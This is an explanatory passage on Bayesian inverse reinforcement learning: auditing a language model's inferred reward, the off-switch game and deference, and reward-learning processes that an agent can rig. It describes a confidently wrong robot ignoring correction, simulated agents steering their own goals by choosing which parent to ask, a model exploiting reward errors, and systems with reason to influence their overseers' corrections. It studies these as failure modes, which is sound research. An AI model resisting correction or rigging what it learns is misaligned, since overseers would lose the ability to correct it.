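With the sampling method, caution lowered the average score by about 4 points and raised the score in the worst tenth by about 2. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 17 points and barely improved the worst tenth, probably because QVIRL's posterior is less accurate for extreme rewards. Caution therefore requires a posterior that is accurate in its tails, which is hard to achieve with a fast approximation. The truly best policy scored −4.1 in the worst tenth because it went through states that the demonstrations gave little information about, so a cautious system would have rejected it.

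In a large environment, QVIRL trains its posterior only on states in the data. Its uncertainty about other states depends on how the network generalises, and may not match the stated prior. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding states from other sources, such as the learner's own attempts at the task. QVIRL can also use its uncertainty to choose where to ask for the next demonstration. In a simulated lunar landing task, this method worked much better than choosing at random.

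### Auditing a language model

The same approach can help auditors infer what training has taught a language model to prefer. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained several small models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from the models' outputs, and could check the result because they knew the true reward.

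Their data were pairs of short continuations of the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the trained model. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the trained model's continuation usually had the higher reward. Each weight started with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

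With Llama-3.2-1B, the volume of the posterior shrank in every round, and the inferred reward became better at picking out the trained model's text. The reward was more uncertain for text unlike the training data. The main test was to retrain the original model on the inferred reward. The model retrained with the first round's posterior learned to exploit errors in the reward, producing repetitive fragments that avoided toxic words but made little sense. Retraining with the posteriors from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as retraining with the original classifier.

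This shows that the inferred reward could replace the classifier for similar prompts, but the two might disagree on very different text. An auditor of a commercial model also might not have the true reward to compare with the inferred one.

A shrinking posterior is also weaker evidence than it appears, because its volume can fall when the data determine some weights precisely and leave others as uncertain as before. The approximation that Bou and colleagues use can hide this ambiguity because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always occur together, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun. The prior variance of each weight is 1, and a learner measures the sum of the weights 100 times, with an error variance of 1. The data contain no information about the difference between the weights, so its variance should stay at 2, but the best approximation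 with independent weights gives it a variance of about 0.02. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the data had determined how much each feature matters.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They require the better text in each of these pairs to score higher by a minimum margin, and prove that this shrinks the feasible set. However, doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so a reward that ranks the pairs correctly but by too small a margin can usually pass once it is scaled up. The requirement therefore excludes more than ties only if the size of the weights is also limited. In their experiments, retraining on the resulting rewards reduced toxicity more than retraining on rewards from standard IRL.

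### Deferring to someone who knows

Bajgar and colleagues present Bayesian IRL as a way to apply three principles that Stuart Russell proposed in 2019. An AI system's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced in 2016, expresses similar ideas as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person may therefore choose to teach the robot, for instance by opening the third door just to show what is inside.

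In 2017, the same researchers used a related game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can go ahead with a plan, switch itself off or let the person decide. If the person knows the rewards and chooses well, letting them decide is on average at least as good as the other two options, because they stop harmful plans and allow the rest.

The three-room example works the same way. Suppose the robot announces that it will open the third door, and a person who knows what is inside can send it to the right-hand room instead. The robot's expected reward is then 36/17, compared with 20/17 if it ignores the person. Its incentive to defer is the difference, about 0.94, which equals the value of asking.

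This incentive disappears as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99.9 percent sure that the third room holds 20, a perfect adviser adds only 0.001 to its expected reward. An adviser who wrongly stops one good plan in a hundred would lower that reward by about 0.19, so the robot earns more by ignoring such an adviser.

Little is lost when the robot stops deferring if it is right, but it may be certain because its prior or its behavioural model is wrong. Suppose the room is empty, and the robot's odds are a million to one in favour of 20. A person who gives the right advice 99 percent of the time tells it to stop. The advice favours an empty room by 99 to 1, but the robot's odds are still about 10,000 to 1 in favour of 20, so it opens the door. If its prior gave an empty room zero probability, no amount of advice would change its mind. The robot therefore has the least incentive to accept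 correction when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to correct it.

Ambiguity about the reward can make deference last longer. If the robot can never tell from its data whether the reward is 0 or 20, it will continue to value advice as long as its prior gives both values substantial probability. But a prior that strongly favours simple rewards could make the robot nearly certain from the start. The person must also know more than the robot, since someone who has never seen the third room can't give useful advice about it.

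### Influencing what the system learns

The argument for asking assumes that the answer reveals a fact the robot can't change. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study what happens when a system can influence the reward function it learns. In their example, a child can ask either parent which career to pursue, and it will adopt the first answer it gets. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking rewards are easier to get. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it gets more reward by asking its mother, and so it chooses its own goal while appearing to learn it.

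They define two conditions that a learning process should meet:

- It is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the average reward function it expects to end up with.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it.

The second condition means that the probability of a reward function after any history is

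P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history),

where the sum is over possible environments. The child's learning meets this condition if its parents are certain to agree and the child doesn't know what they will say. Asking either parent then reveals the same fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent's goal is for white or black to win a chess game, and the agent plays the side that is supposed to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal is to lose. Each goal still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. But the agent would choose to swap, because losing is much easier than winning.

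Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whatever the correct career is, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. It accepts a certain loss of reward to get an easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process could lead to sacrifices like this if the reward functions were suitably reassigned to different outcomes.

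Simulated agents trained on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the agent did | Its true reward | Reward for the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, although it knew the answer, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
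| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". But if it did not ask, its learning process gave each career a probability of ½, so taking the money appeared to be worth 4.9.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy. For example, designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward function they would have written down in an hour's time if they had never turned the agent on. The agent could still interfere with what they actually write, but doing so would not change the reward function it was told to maximise. In the grid, the best-performing agents pursued the career the mother would have named if asked. If they already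 knew her answer, they went straight to the matching item, the money or the stethoscope. If each parent was equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the agents asked the mother first.

This remedy requires designers to specify in advance what counts as asking and whose answer matters. It also leaves less room for later corrections. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. Keeping the option to correct what the system learns may therefore give the system a reason to influence those corrections.
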